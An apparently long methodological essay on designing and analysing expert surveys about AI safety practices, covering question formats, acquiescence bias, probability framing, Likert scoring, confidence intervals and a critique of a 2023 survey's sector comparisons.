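If the researchers had asked only whether "stakeholders should help set thresholds", they would probably have found broad agreement and missed the opposition to leaving the job to governments or companies alone.

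The survey used the same approach for different kinds of threshold. Respondents supported basing some thresholds on a model's capabilities and safeguards (mean rating 1.13), on estimates of risk (1.07) and on capabilities that would be unacceptable whatever the safeguards (1.01). The statement about basing some on training compute had a mean of only 0.28, and its ratings varied more than those of any other statement in the survey. Because the wording was nearly the same each time, the lower score probably reflects doubts about compute itself.

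Further statements showed what respondents disagreed about. They mostly agreed that compute thresholds should not be used alone to decide whether a system is unacceptably risky (1.20). They moderately supported using them to select systems for closer examination (0.68), and opposed having only one compute threshold (−0.53). A policymaker could conclude that compute is more acceptable for choosing which systems to examine than for making the final decision about their risk.

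The list of alternatives was still incomplete. Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that they never directly asked whether thresholds were a suitable tool, or for which problems, and that the survey may therefore have implied that thresholds were desirable. Its many questions about compute and capabilities may also have suggested that thresholds should concern the model rather than, say, how people use it. Some respondents questioned in their comments whether to use thresholds at all, and four thought the fixed answers were too restrictive for people who rejected the survey's assumptions. An opening statement such as "Governments should regulate advanced AI without fixed thresholds" would have given those people something to agree with.

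### Making experts choose

An expert can strongly agree with 40 practices at once, but a company or regulator often has to decide which to adopt first. Uuk and colleagues therefore asked respondents to choose the ten measures that would work best together. Almost two-thirds included third-party audits. A ban on high-stakes uses ranked higher in these selections than when respondents rated each measure separately, and access for outside researchers ranked lower. The researchers suggest that some measures may add less when others are already in place, but they warn that respondents may have answered inconsistently in a long survey.

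Results of this kind need a baseline. If everyone picked ten of the 27 measures at random, each measure would appear on 10/27, or 37%, of the lists. Uuk and colleagues note that respondents chose each of the eight priority measures more than 40% of the time. A measure chosen just over 40% of the time is barely above chance, while third-party audits are far above it.

Asking for a single choice separates priorities even more sharply. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. When respondents could select as many harms as they liked, disinformation was among the three most common answers. When asked what one thing worried them most, only 9% named misinformation and 3% named existential risk. A single choice doesn't record respondents' other concerns, so the 3% figure doesn't show that the other 97% consider existential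 risk unlikely or unimportant.

Ranking keeps more of that information, though few people can carefully rank more than about ten items. It also doesn't show how strongly an expert prefers one item to the next. An expert who considers her first two choices almost equal and her third nearly useless would still rank them 1, 2, 3.

A budget question shows how much more an expert values one practice than another. The team gives each expert 100 points to divide among a list of practices, perhaps eight. Of two experts who strongly agree with both audits and incident reporting, one might give audits 60 points and incident reporting 5, while the other gives each 25. The team has to explain what the points represent, because an expert may give incident reporting few points simply because it is inexpensive. The team could list a rough price for each practice, but the answers would then depend on those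 prices. Budgets also work less well when practices depend on each other, such as an audit and a rule that requires acting on its findings.

A stated trade-off puts the cost into the question. The Unjournal's first reviewer wondered whether respondents would still support red teaming or third-party audits if these significantly delayed product releases. Researchers can find out by asking for the longest delay each expert would accept for an audit. Suppose 60 experts answer as follows:

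| Longest acceptable delay | Experts | Support for an audit that takes this long |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 100% |
| One week | 9 | 95% |
| One month | 21 | 80% |
| Three months | 18 | 45% |
| Six months | 9 | 15% |

The last column shows the share of respondents who would accept at least that delay, so for one month it is (21 + 18 + 9)/60 = 80%. An ordinary agreement statement might have produced a figure near 100% without showing that a three-month audit would lose majority support.

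A statement that poses a trade-off works only if the two options are clear and conflict with each other. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of a leading AI association in which 77% gave priority to designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% to pursuing AGI directly. Few people would reject an "acceptable" balance, and someone could pursue AGI while insisting on one. Experts may also doubt the stated cost. If a statement says an audit would cause a three-month delay, a respondent who thinks a good audit takes a week may disagree because she doubts the delay, not because she opposes the audit.

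These formats take more time and thought than agreement ratings, so a team can't use them for all 40 practices. It could ask for agreement with every practice, then have each expert choose the ten that matter most, and ask about delay or money only for the five practices closest to becoming rules.

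## Acquiescence and other habits of answering

Even when a statement is clearly worded, people may agree with it out of habit, which is known as acquiescence. A respondent who clicks "agree" on everything adds as much to the count of supporters for third-party audits as one who has thought hard about them.

### Why people agree

More than a hundred studies have found that some people agree with almost any assertion, according to Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*. They describe three explanations, each with some evidence behind it:

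- Some people are polite by temperament and agree to avoid friction.
- Some assume that the researchers believe the statement, and defer to them as people of higher status.
- Some are saving effort. People tend to test a claim by looking for reasons it might be true, so someone who stops thinking early has mostly found reasons to agree.

The last explanation comes from Jon Krosnick's theory of satisficing, which means settling for an answer that is good enough. Krosnick and Presser (2009) write in *Question and Questionnaire Design* that a careful respondent interprets the question, searches her memory, combines what she finds into a judgement, and picks the answer option that fits. In weak satisficing, she takes all four steps but less thoroughly. She might remember one outside test that caught a serious flaw and agree that developers should commission audits, without trying to recall audits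 that missed something. In strong satisficing, she skips searching her memory and forming a judgement, and picks whatever looks reasonable.

According to Krosnick and Presser, how often people answer this way depends on the difficulty of the task and the respondent's ability and motivation. Experts should do well on ability, which includes practice in thinking about the topic and having opinions ready. They may also care about the result. But a long questionnaire tires them like anyone else, and many panellists rate practices outside their own specialty. Politeness could be a bigger problem than usual, because respondents in a small field often know the researchers.

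### Measuring acquiescence with opposite statements

Researchers can detect acquiescence by giving opposite versions of a statement to two random halves of a panel. Suppose 20% of people always agree, and of the rest, 60% favour audits and 40% oppose them. Then about 68% of one half would agree with a statement supporting audits, and about 52% of the other half would agree with a statement opposing them. These figures add up to 120%, and the extra 20 points are the share of people who always agree.

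- Half the panel rates "developers should commission a third-party audit". Agreement is 20% + 0.6 × 80% = 68%.
- The other half rates "developers should not commission a third-party audit". Agreement is 20% + 0.4 × 80% = 52%.

The two figures add up to 120%. They would add up to 100% if everyone had answered sincerely, so the extra 20 points are an estimate of the share who always agree. Excluding those people gives (68 − 20)/80 = 60% as the estimated support among everyone else.

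This calculation depends on several assumptions, and the most fragile is that nobody gives a neutral answer. Suppose that among the sincere respondents 60% favour audits, 20% oppose them and 20% are neutral. Agreement is then 68% with the first version and 36% with the second. The total is 104%, only 4 points above 100%, so most of the acquiescence is hidden. It is better to compare agreement with the first version (68%) to *disagreement* with the second (48%), because that gap is 20 points with or without neutral answers.

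The two statements also have to be opposites. An expert who thinks audits should be optional will reject both "should" and "should not", which hides some acquiescence. "Developers need not commission a third-party audit" is a closer opposite. The calculation assumes that nobody always disagrees. If 20% always agree and 5% always disagree, the excess is only 15 points.

Small panels also make the effect hard to measure. With 25 people in each half, the 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 27 points, so a single pair of statements provides almost no evidence. Pooling answers across many practices gives a much more precise estimate. With 50 people each rating 40 practices, half of them in reversed form, the margin of error on the average gap would be about four points if all the answers were independent. In practice it would be wider, because one person's answers tend to be correlated.

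Asking every respondent both versions would give more data, but people remember their first answer. Saris and colleagues cite research suggesting that people need at least 20 minutes to forget it, and the median respondent finished the whole 2023 practices survey in 11 minutes.

### Do educated people acquiesce less?

Older research generally found that less educated people acquiesce more. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* (Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein, 2026) is the best recent test. In a 2020 experiment, Americans judged political claims that were each worded in one of two opposite ways, for instance that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump or that he had not. Acquiescence averaged about 15 percentage points and seemed to be largest among the least educated. But the data file gave 14 people an education level of −3105, the survey platform's code for "none of the above". When Cruz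 and colleagues removed those 14 people, the pattern reversed, and people with postgraduate degrees appeared to acquiesce most.

The team repeated the experiment in August 2025 on two online panels. Among 2,193 people on the original platform, acquiescence averaged about 12 points and again rose with education. Among 3,036 people on a better-run panel, it was about 5 points and had no link to education. Cruz and colleagues conclude that the postgraduate effect came from careless and fraudulent respondents, some of whom probably claimed degrees they didn't have. Excluding people who failed attention checks shrank the effect but did not remove it.

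So a doctorate may not protect against acquiescence, but good recruitment seems to reduce it a lot, which is encouraging for a panel picked by name. Both panels consisted of ordinary Americans judging news stories, though, and specialists judging practices in their own field could behave quite differently. It would therefore be a mistake to try to correct the results of an AI survey by subtracting 5 points.

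The thresholds survey provides some indirect evidence about AI experts. Most respondents rejected the statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds, so the panel was not simply agreeing with every statement, but respondents may still have had a mild tendency to agree when unsure.

### What this means for the 2023 survey

All 50 statements in the 2023 practices survey were worded in favour of a practice, so someone who agreed from habit would have given the same answers as someone who supported every practice, and no analysis of the data can tell them apart. Schuett and colleagues recorded no disagreement with seven of the practices, which could reflect either real unanimity or a reluctance to disagree.

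At most 42% of the people who rated the statement on notifying other labs can have agreed with everything, because only 16 of those 38 people agreed with that statement. The anonymous ratings are public, so anyone could tighten this limit by counting the respondents who agreed with every statement they rated.

Suppose the true share was 20%. The table shows what support would have been among the other 80%:

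| Practice | Reported agreement | Support among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party model audits | 98.0% | 97.5% |
| Average of all 50 practices | 85.2% | 81.5% |
| Avoid jumps in capability | 56.8% | 46.0% |
| Notify other labs before deployment | 42.1% | 27.6% |

The order of the practices stays the same, and the gaps between them grow. If acquiescence affects every statement equally, a reader can still trust the finding that audits have more support than avoiding jumps in capability. Claims about levels of support are less reliable. In this example, avoiding jumps in capability loses its majority, so the headline finding that all practices but one had majority support no longer holds.

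Near-unanimous results look robust here only because the example assumes that the same people agree with everything. Experts may be more likely to agree by default only on items where they have no settled view. If 30% of the panel had no opinion on audits and agreed anyway, real support would be 68%. Such people could choose "I don't know", as a quarter of the panel did for enterprise risk management, but nobody knows how many others guessed.

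Selective agreement can also change the ranking. Suppose everyone on a panel has a view on practice A, and 70% support it. Practice B is less familiar, so 40% of the panel have no view and agree out of habit, while 60% of the others support it. Practice B then scores 40% + 0.6 × 60% = 76% and ranks above A, even though it has less support among people with a view. Vague wording makes this worse because it makes a view harder to form.

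### Answers that look responsible

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. An employee of an AI company may not want to be the person who rejects a safety practice, even in an anonymous survey. Because of this bias, Yamamoto Ravenor (2025) avoided direct questions, such as whether AI is necessary, in *Academics and Generative AI*. The survey of 214 academics instead combined answers about their skill, habits and confidence with AI. Yamamoto Ravenor assumed that the bias exists and did not measure it.

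Opposite statements don't reveal social desirability bias. Someone who wants to look responsible will agree that developers should commission audits and reject the statement that they need not. Those answers are consistent, so they would pass the test for acquiescence.

Survey researchers sometimes use a list experiment for sensitive subjects. Half the respondents see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "my company has released a model that its safety team wanted to delay". Everyone reports only how many of the statements are true. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% of people presumably counted the sensitive statement. With 25 people in each half and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error would be around 55 percentage points, so the method is too imprecise for most expert panels. Anonymous surveys are more realistic,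 as are questions that specify the delay a practice would cause, because respondents can more easily say that a six-week delay is too long than that they oppose audits.

### The same answer down the page

Straightlining means giving the same or nearly the same answer to every item in a block. Identical answer options encourage it, because respondents learn the pattern and stop reading closely. In a list where every statement recommends a precaution, a column of "strongly agree" might reflect laziness or conviction. Including statements that conflict helps to distinguish the two. A respondent who strongly agrees that governments alone should set thresholds, and also that companies alone should, probably did not read the statements closely.

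The order of the statements also affects the answers. An audit may seem modest to an expert who has just endorsed a pause in development, but demanding to one who has just rated a simple risk assessment. Krosnick and Presser report the conventional advice to group questions by topic and move from general to specific. A team can follow this advice and still randomise the order of the topics and of the statements within each one. Randomising spreads order effects across the list but doesn't remove them from the overall average.

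### Percentages, odds and other numbers

The format in which people give an estimate can change it enormously. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a 2023 post by the Forecasting Research Institute, introduced the results of a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters estimated risks to humanity. The researchers also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public, whose median estimate for the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up with the same sample, they showed people examples of probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, then asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median answer was 1 in 15 million.

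The second estimate is 750,000 times lower than the first. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. The researchers changed both the format and the examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Someone who thinks extinction is nearly impossible may write 1% because it feels like the smallest normal percentage, and a list that includes lightning deaths makes much smaller numbers feel normal.

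People often cite this result in arguments about expert forecasts, but the respondents were college graduates, and experts with settled estimates may be harder to sway. The gap came up again when Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, criticised the wording of a later survey. Connacher Murphy, a researcher on that survey, replied that the gap was mainly a problem with measuring very low probabilities and that the team was testing for framing effects in its expert panel.

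Bouchard also gave an example with real experts. In the AI Impacts survey of researchers, the median date for AI that could do everything people can do was 69 years later when the question asked about occupations than when it asked about tasks. Murphy objected that the two questions may not mean the same thing. An expert could reasonably expect AI to manage every task long before it could take over every job, although 69 years is a large gap to explain that way.

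This problem arises whenever a survey of safety practices asks for a quantity, such as the highest acceptable risk or the longest acceptable delay. Krosnick and Presser advise letting people write in a number, because a set of ranges suggests which answers are normal. Three months looks like a long audit delay if the options stop at six months, but a short one if they go up to three years. For very small probabilities, a team could randomly assign half the panel to answer in percentages and half in odds, give no examples, and publish both medians.

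### Comparing the remedies

Textbooks usually recommend correcting for acquiescence by balancing the list, so that half the statements favour precaution and half oppose it. This works tolerably when researchers add many items into one score, such as general support for regulation. People who agree with everything then score near the middle of the scale, though Saris and colleagues point out that there is no reason to think they belong there. Balancing works badly when researchers report each practice separately, because reversing the statement on whistleblowers does not correct for acquiescence in answers to the one on audits.

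Reversed statements also cause misreading. Saris and colleagues compared the statements that doctors "usually" and "rarely" discuss treatment with their patients. Answers to the "rarely" version contained more random error, in line with earlier findings that people make more mistakes when they have to disagree with a negative statement. On a nearly unanimous panel, such mistakes can look just like acquiescence. Suppose 95% of experts support audits, and one in ten misreads "developers need not commission audits" as its opposite. Then only 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 10% = 86% will appear to reject the reversed statement, nine points fewer than support audits.

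An item-specific question offers answers that name the thing the researchers want to measure, instead of asking whether people agree with a statement. For example, instead of rating their agreement with "doctors usually discuss treatment with their patients", people say how often doctors do it, from "never or almost never" to "always or almost always". Saris and colleagues tested such questions in four experiments within the European Social Survey, which interviews random samples of the public. Respondents answered the same questions twice, about an hour apart, in two formats that the researchers assigned at random. A statistical model then estimated the quality of each question, meaning the share of variation in answers that came from people's opinions and not from the format or random error.

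| Subject | Countries | Item-specific | Agree/disagree or true/not true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors (two questions) | 14 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.18–0.40 |
| The respondent's own job | 10 | 0.76–0.82 | 0.58–0.64 |
| Which immigrants to admit | 23 | 0.76–0.89 | 0.44–0.51 |
| Effects of immigration | 23 | 0.76–0.81 | 0.21–0.47 |

In the last experiment, the agree/disagree format did better with five answer options than with seven or eleven. A third question about doctors, on whether they keep the whole truth from patients, was an exception to the general pattern. The item-specific version scored 0.21, compared with 0.48 for agreement with "usually", and the researchers suspect that most people didn't know the answer.

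These differences are large, but acquiescence may not explain all of them. Saris and colleagues note that people also read the scale differently. Two people may both strongly disagree that they are usually happy, one because she is miserable and the other because he is certain that he is neither happy nor unhappy.

*Towards a reconsideration of the use of agree-disagree questions* (Dykema, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2021) reviews 20 experiments with less one-sided results. Four studies found more acquiescence with agree/disagree questions, and four found no consistent difference. Three found higher validity for item-specific questions, none found it for agree/disagree questions, and six found no consistent difference. Results on straightlining were mixed. The review still recommends item-specific questions for most purposes, which seems right, since they rarely do worse. But the paired questions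 often differed in several ways, so it is hard to tell which change helped.

Item-specific questions about safety practices take some thought to write because "should" has no obvious scale. One option is to ask "For which frontier models should developers commission a third-party audit before release?" and offer the answers "none", "a few", "most" and "all". The same answers would fit many other practices, which keeps the questionnaire short. But reusing them may reduce the benefit of item-specific questions, which seems to come partly from making people read new answer options each time. Dykema and colleagues cite eye-tracking studies in which respondents looked longer at item-specific options when the options changed from question to question.

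Cruz and colleagues prefer to show people both positions and make them choose. An expert would pick between "developers should commission an audit before every major release" and "developers should decide case by case whether an audit is worthwhile". Acquiescence favors neither answer, and both sound responsible, which should also reduce social desirability bias.

| Remedy | What it helps with | Main drawback |
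|---|---|---|
| Balanced list | Acquiescence in a combined score | Doesn't correct single practices, and people misread reversed items |
| Split wording | Measures average acquiescence | Needs many answers, and misreading can inflate the estimate |
| Item-specific answers | Acquiescence and confusion about the scale | Takes longer to write and to answer |
| Choice between two positions | Acquiescence and some social desirability | Loses people who reject both positions |
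| Random order | Order effects and fatigue | Does nothing about acquiescence |

A team with 60 experts and 40 practices could use item-specific answers throughout, in random order, and add a choice between two positions for the five most important practices. To compare its results with those of 2023, it would also have to keep some of the old agreement statements. It could give those to a random half of the panel and the new questions to the other half. If 90% agree that developers should commission audits but only 65% say that most or all frontier models need one, the team should publish both figures and base any recommendation on the 65%.

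## Analysing ratings from a small panel

Most teams convert the ratings to numbers and average them. With only 51 respondents, a team's choices at this stage can affect a result as much as the opinions of several experts.

### Why an average needs equal steps

The five answers to a Likert item form an ordinal scale. *Ordinal data, metadata, and models* (2021) describes ordinal data as values that have only an order. "Strongly agree" is above "somewhat agree", but the questionnaire doesn't establish how far above. Scoring the answers as −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and averaging them treats every step as the same size.

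In the 2023 practices survey, the order of two security practices depends on whether a strong answer counts for 2 points or 3. The last two columns give the mean with the usual 2 points and with 3.

| Labs should | Strongly disagree | Somewhat disagree | Neutral | Somewhat agree | Strongly agree | Mean (±2) | Mean (±3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share security information with each other | 0 | 0 | 2 | 15 | 20 | 1.49 | 2.03 |
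| Follow information security standards | 3 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 31 | 1.48 | 2.11 |

With the usual scores, sharing information has very slightly higher average support than security standards. If strong opinions count for more, security standards score higher. Neither scoring is more correct than the other, so the two practices are effectively tied on average support. However, three people strongly opposed security standards, while nobody opposed sharing information.

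The median, the middle answer when all the answers are in order, doesn't depend on the size of the steps between answer options. But it does little to distinguish practices when a panel is nearly unanimous. In 2023, 33 of the 50 practices had a median of 2 and another 15 had a median of 1. One person's answer can also move the median by a whole point. On releasing models in stages, 25 people strongly agreed and 26 chose something lower, so the median was 1. If one person had moved from "somewhat agree" to "strongly agree", it would have been 2.

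Readers learn most from the full distribution of ratings. Staged release had a mean of 1.33, close to the 1.25 for not open-sourcing powerful models without showing that this is safe, but two people disagreed with staged release and seven with the limit on open-sourcing. A standards body would want to talk to those seven people before drafting a standard.

In the research-priorities survey by O'Brien and colleagues, 12 people rated the importance of building AI systems whose safety can be verified. Their mean rating was 3.92 on a scale from 1 to 5, almost the same as the average for all areas. But the variance was 2.63, which is possible only if several people gave ratings near each end of the scale. The average rating of "fairly important" therefore doesn't reflect the opinions of many of the 12 people.

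### The dispute over treating ratings as numbers

Statisticians have disagreed for decades about whether t-tests and similar methods give reliable answers for Likert ratings in practice. Geoff Norman, a researcher in medical education, argued in 2010 that they usually do, even when samples are small and the ratings are lopsided.

Liddell and Kruschke (2018) disagreed in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*. They searched three psychology journals for articles that mentioned "Likert" and found that every one that analysed ordinal data had treated it as ordinary numbers. *Ordinal Models*, an introduction to the alternatives, gives the count as 68 articles. Liddell and Kruschke showed that treating ordinal data this way can produce false alarms, miss real differences and reverse the order of two groups.

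A practice with more support on average can get a lower mean rating. Suppose each expert has an exact level of support for a practice, and picks "strongly agree" (scored 2) above 1.5, "somewhat agree" (scored 1) from 0.5 to 1.5, and so on down to "strongly disagree" (scored −2). Support for practice A has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 2.5, while support for practice B has a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8. If both follow a bell curve, the mean rating will be about 1.07 for A and 1.46 for B. This happens because A's keenest supporters can't go above "strongly agree", while its opponents still lower the mean.

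Large gaps between practices usually remain under any sensible scoring, and so do gaps between sets of ratings with a similar spread. The order of practices can depend on the scoring when ratings bunch at the top of the scale and some practices divide people more than others, which fairly describes the 2023 results. But the reversal above relies on an assumption about opinions beyond the end of the scale, which nobody observed. A team can avoid most of the dispute by publishing the count for every answer, as Schuett and colleagues did, and by treating differences of a tenth of a point as ties.

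### Who belongs in the denominator

Thirty-eight people responded to the 2023 statement that labs should notify other labs before deploying powerful models. One strongly disagreed, four somewhat disagreed, 11 were neutral, 12 somewhat agreed, four strongly agreed and six didn't know.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreed, among everyone who answered | 16/38 = 42% |
| Agreed, among everyone who gave a rating | 16/32 = 50% |
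| Agreed, among everyone who took a side | 16/21 = 76% |
| Mean rating | 14/32 = 0.44 |

All four figures are correct, so a lobbyist could report minority support, an even split or three-quarters support without misquoting the data. The mean is positive because neutral answers count as zero and supporters outnumbered opponents by about three to one. A sharply divided panel could have produced the same mean of 0.44, for example if 19 people strongly agreed, one was neutral and 12 strongly disagreed.

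Excluding "I don't know" answers can also change the order of practices. Avoiding jumps in capability had 56.8% agreement and notifying parties whom a model will harm had 55.6%. Among people who gave a rating, the figures are 63.6% and 71.4%, which puts notifying parties ahead. The headline finding that all practices but one had majority support still holds, but only narrowly, because agreement with the remaining practice rises to exactly half, which is not a majority.

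The right denominator depends on what the team wants to claim. For "most of the panel supports this", it is everyone who answered, including those who chose "I don't know". For "most people with a view support this", it is only those who gave a rating. The first is the safer main figure for a claim about best practice, since someone who doesn't know has not endorsed the practice. The team should report the share of "I don't know" answers beside it. A high share may mean that the practice is unfamiliar, that the wording is poor or that experts are undecided, and each of these calls for different follow-up.

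Researchers should not recode "I don't know" as neutral. A neutral expert may have weighed a practice and found the arguments balanced, while one who doesn't know may never have heard of it. Recoding would lower the mean for notifying other labs from 0.44 to 0.37. Calculating the highest and lowest possible support is more informative. If all six experts who answered "I don't know" came to agree, support would be 22/38, or 58%, and if none did, it would stay at 42%.

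### An interval for 50 out of 51

A percentage from a small panel needs some indication of how much it could vary. The usual formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly near 0% and 100%. For the 50 of 51 people who supported third-party audits, it gives a range from 94% to 102%.

The Wilson interval avoids this. Its two limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n is the number of people and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For audits:

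1. p = 50/51 = 0.9804, and z²/n = 3.8416/51 = 0.0753.
2. The first part of the numerator is 0.9804 + 0.0377 = 1.0181.
3. The part after ± is 1.96 × √(0.000377 + 0.000369) = 0.0535.
4. Dividing by 1.0753 gives limits of 0.897 and 0.997.

The interval therefore runs from about 90% to 99.7%. It extends much further below 98% than above it because the proportion cannot exceed 100%.

Less popular practices have much wider intervals. When the denominator includes everyone who answered, the interval is 28% to 58% for notifying other labs and 41% to 71% for avoiding jumps in capability. The survey cannot establish which of the two has less support in any wider group, or even whether a majority there supports notifying other labs.

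These intervals treat the panel as a random draw from a very large population. When the population is small, the sample covers a larger share of it, so statisticians multiply the margin of error by the finite population correction, √((N − n)/(N − 1)). With N = 92 invited experts and n = 51 respondents, this is √(41/91) = 0.67. The margin for a practice on which respondents split evenly shrinks from 13.7 to 9.2 percentage points, and the lower limit for audits rises from about 90% to about 93%. If all 92 experts had answered, the correction would be zero because there would be no missing answers to estimate. If the population of interest is 10,000 AI researchers, the correction is 0.997 and has almost no effect.

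Both formulas assume that the panel is a random sample. The correction treats the 41 missing experts as if they were left out at random, but they didn't answer. Without that assumption, support for audits among the 92 could be as low as 54%, as the earlier nonresponse calculation showed. The interval also doesn't account for experts who were never on the list. A team can still publish Wilson intervals, because they keep readers from making too much of small gaps, but it should describe them as the uncertainty that would remain even if the panel were a random sample.

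### What groups of 25 and 13 can reveal

Comparisons between sectors rely on even fewer people. In 2023, 25 respondents chose AGI labs as a sector, 13 chose academia and 13 belonged to civil society. If half of a group agrees, the ordinary margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/25), or about 20 points, for lab staff and about 27 points for academics. The margin for the difference between them is about 34 points. A gap between 50% agreement among lab staff and 80% among academics would fall within that margin.

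With so few respondents, a test will probably miss a difference between groups, even a large one. Suppose 80% of all lab staff and 50% of all academics support a practice. With 25 respondents from labs and 13 from academia, a standard test would detect that gap a little less than half the time. If the researchers also corrected for testing 50 practices, the chance would fall below 10%.

The lack of significant differences on single practices in 2023 therefore doesn't mean that the sectors agreed, and Schuett and colleagues themselves warned that tests on so few people can be "capricious" and insensitive. On notifying a state actor before deployment, lab staff averaged 0.55 and academics 1.45. From the published standard errors, a rough 95% interval for that gap of 0.90 runs from 0.26 to 1.54. The data are compatible with a slight difference of emphasis and with a serious disagreement about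 the role of governments, but hardly with identical views. (This is one of the largest gaps on a list of 50, though. Even if lab staff and academics didn't differ on any practice, luck would produce at least one gap this convincing about a quarter of the time.)

To show that sectors agree, a team has to test for agreement directly. It decides in advance what gap would be too small to matter, say 10 percentage points, and then checks whether the whole confidence interval for the difference is within 10 points of zero. For a practice with about 50% support, this would take at least 190 people in each sector. Few areas of AI safety have that many experts in every sector, so most teams should report each group's answers and say that they can't tell whether the groups differ.

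### A sector test that counted ratings as people

The claim that lab staff were the most supportive rests on a test across all 50 practices together. The test compared lab staff with academics (U = 325,295) and with civil society (U = 1,106,715), and both p-values were below 0.001. These U values show that something went wrong in the analysis. Schuett and colleagues gave the result its own heading in their summary for a wider audience.

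U comes from the Mann-Whitney test, which uses only the order of the ratings and so suits an ordinal scale. The test pairs every member of one group with every member of the other, and U is the number of pairs in which the member of the first group gave the higher rating, with ties counting as half. There are 25 × 13 = 325 pairs of a lab employee and an academic, so U cannot be more than 325, but the reported value is about a thousand times larger.

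The researchers must have compared individual ratings instead of people. Twenty-five people rating up to 50 practices can supply 1,250 ratings, and 13 people can supply 650. That allows up to 812,500 pairs with one rating from each group, and the value of 325,295 is within that limit. But the test assumes that every rating is independent, and 45 ratings from one person are not. An expert who likes precautions will tend to rate most of them highly, and the test would count her ratings as if they came from 45 different people.

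The second value, 1,106,715, is stranger because it exceeds the maximum of 812,500 for groups of this size. The appendices don't explain it. Even comparing lab staff with everyone else in the sector tables would give only about 1.0 million pairs (roughly 1,120 ratings on one side and 895 on the other). The number may be a misprint, or it may come from a comparison the paper doesn't describe. Outsiders can't rerun the test because the public data omit respondents' sectors.

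A smaller problem is that the text gives 13 people each for academia and civil society, while the appendix gives 11. People could tick several sectors, so some of the 13 probably also worked at a lab. If the test used the larger groups, it counted those people on both sides of the comparison.

The design effect shows how much difference the pooling makes. It is the factor by which correlated answers inflate the variance of an average:

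design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of ratings per person, about 45, and ρ is the correlation between two ratings by the same person, after adjusting for differences in popularity between practices. Dividing the 2,285 ratings by the design effect gives the number of independent ratings that would carry the same information.

| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent ratings |
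|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2,285 |
| 0.1 | 5.4 | 423 |
| 0.2 | 9.8 | 233 |
| 0.5 | 23.0 | 99 |
| 1 | 45.0 | 51 |

In the last row, each person gives the same answer to every statement, so the survey has only as many independent answers as it has people. The paper does not report ρ, but anyone could estimate it from the public ratings. If ρ were 0.2, the true standard error would be about 3.1 (√9.8) times the one the test assumed. A difference of 3.3 standard errors, just enough for a p-value of 0.001, would then be only 1.05 standard errors, which has a p-value of about 0.29. The original difference may have been larger than 3.3 standard errors, so it might still be significant. But the sector averages in the text also don't match those in the appendix, and together these problems leave little reason to believe that lab staff were more supportive.

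The simplest remedy is to average each person's ratings, so that everyone counts once, and then compare the 25 averages from lab staff with those from academics. The averages should include only the 30 required statements, because otherwise someone who skipped the less popular optional ones would look more supportive than someone who rated them.

### Holm's correction

Testing 50 practices separately also risks false positives. If the sectors don't differ on any of the practices and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%.

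Holm's correction, which Schuett and colleagues used, keeps that chance at 5% or less. The researchers put the p-values in order from smallest to largest. They compare the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, and stop at the first one that is too large. Suppose three comparisons between sectors give p-values of 0.004, 0.020 and 0.060:

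| p-value | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.05/3 = 0.017 | Significant |
| 0.020 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | Significant |
| 0.060 | 0.05/1 = 0.050 | Not significant |

The simpler Bonferroni correction would use 0.017 every time and would reject the second result as well.

The 2023 paper wrongly describes Holm's correction as running from the highest p-value to the lowest. It also lists a limit of 0.017 for both of its significant sector comparisons. Neither error affects the outcome, since both p-values were below 0.001. But Holm's correction adjusts only for the number of tests. It cannot correct a p-value that is far too small because the test treated each rating as if it came from a different person.

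### Models that keep track of who gave each rating

A multilevel ordinal model handles the uneven steps, the repeated ratings and the comparison between groups together. It assumes that an expert's support for a practice is the sum of several parts:

support = popularity of the practice + the expert's general leaning + effect of the sector + random variation

The model then estimates four cut-points that divide support into the five answers. The cut-points don't have to be evenly spaced, so "strongly agree" can be far above "somewhat agree" if that fits the data.

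Suppose a practice has a popularity of 1.0, the cut-point for agreeing at all is −0.4, and the cut-point for agreeing strongly is 0.8. If random variation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an expert with an average leaning has a 92% chance of agreeing and a 58% chance of agreeing strongly. For a more sceptical expert, with a leaning of −0.7, the chances are 76% and 31%. Because the model includes a leaning for each person, 45 high ratings from one enthusiast are mostly evidence about her and not about her whole sector.

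Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) wrote a tutorial on fitting ordinal models with free software, so the technical barrier is fairly low. *Ordinal Models* explains why the extra work can be worthwhile. Methods that treat ratings as ordinary numbers assume more information than the ratings contain, while rank tests such as Mann-Whitney discard some of that information and are hard to extend to complicated data.

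For a panel of 51, the main benefit of the model is that it shows how uncertain the estimates are. With only 25 lab staff and about a dozen academics to compare, the sector effect could usually be positive or negative. The model also adds assumptions, such as that everyone uses the same cut-points. "I don't know" is not a point on the scale, so researchers have to leave those answers out or model them separately. A team without a statistician would do better to publish the full distributions and one average per person than to fit a model that nobody on the team can check.

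### Rankings from three raters

Forecasting new capabilities ranked first in the research-priorities survey, although only three people rated its importance. If one of them had chosen 4 instead of 5, the area's promise score would have dropped from 21.25 to 19.83 and it would have ranked third. If that person had chosen 3, it would have ranked sixth.

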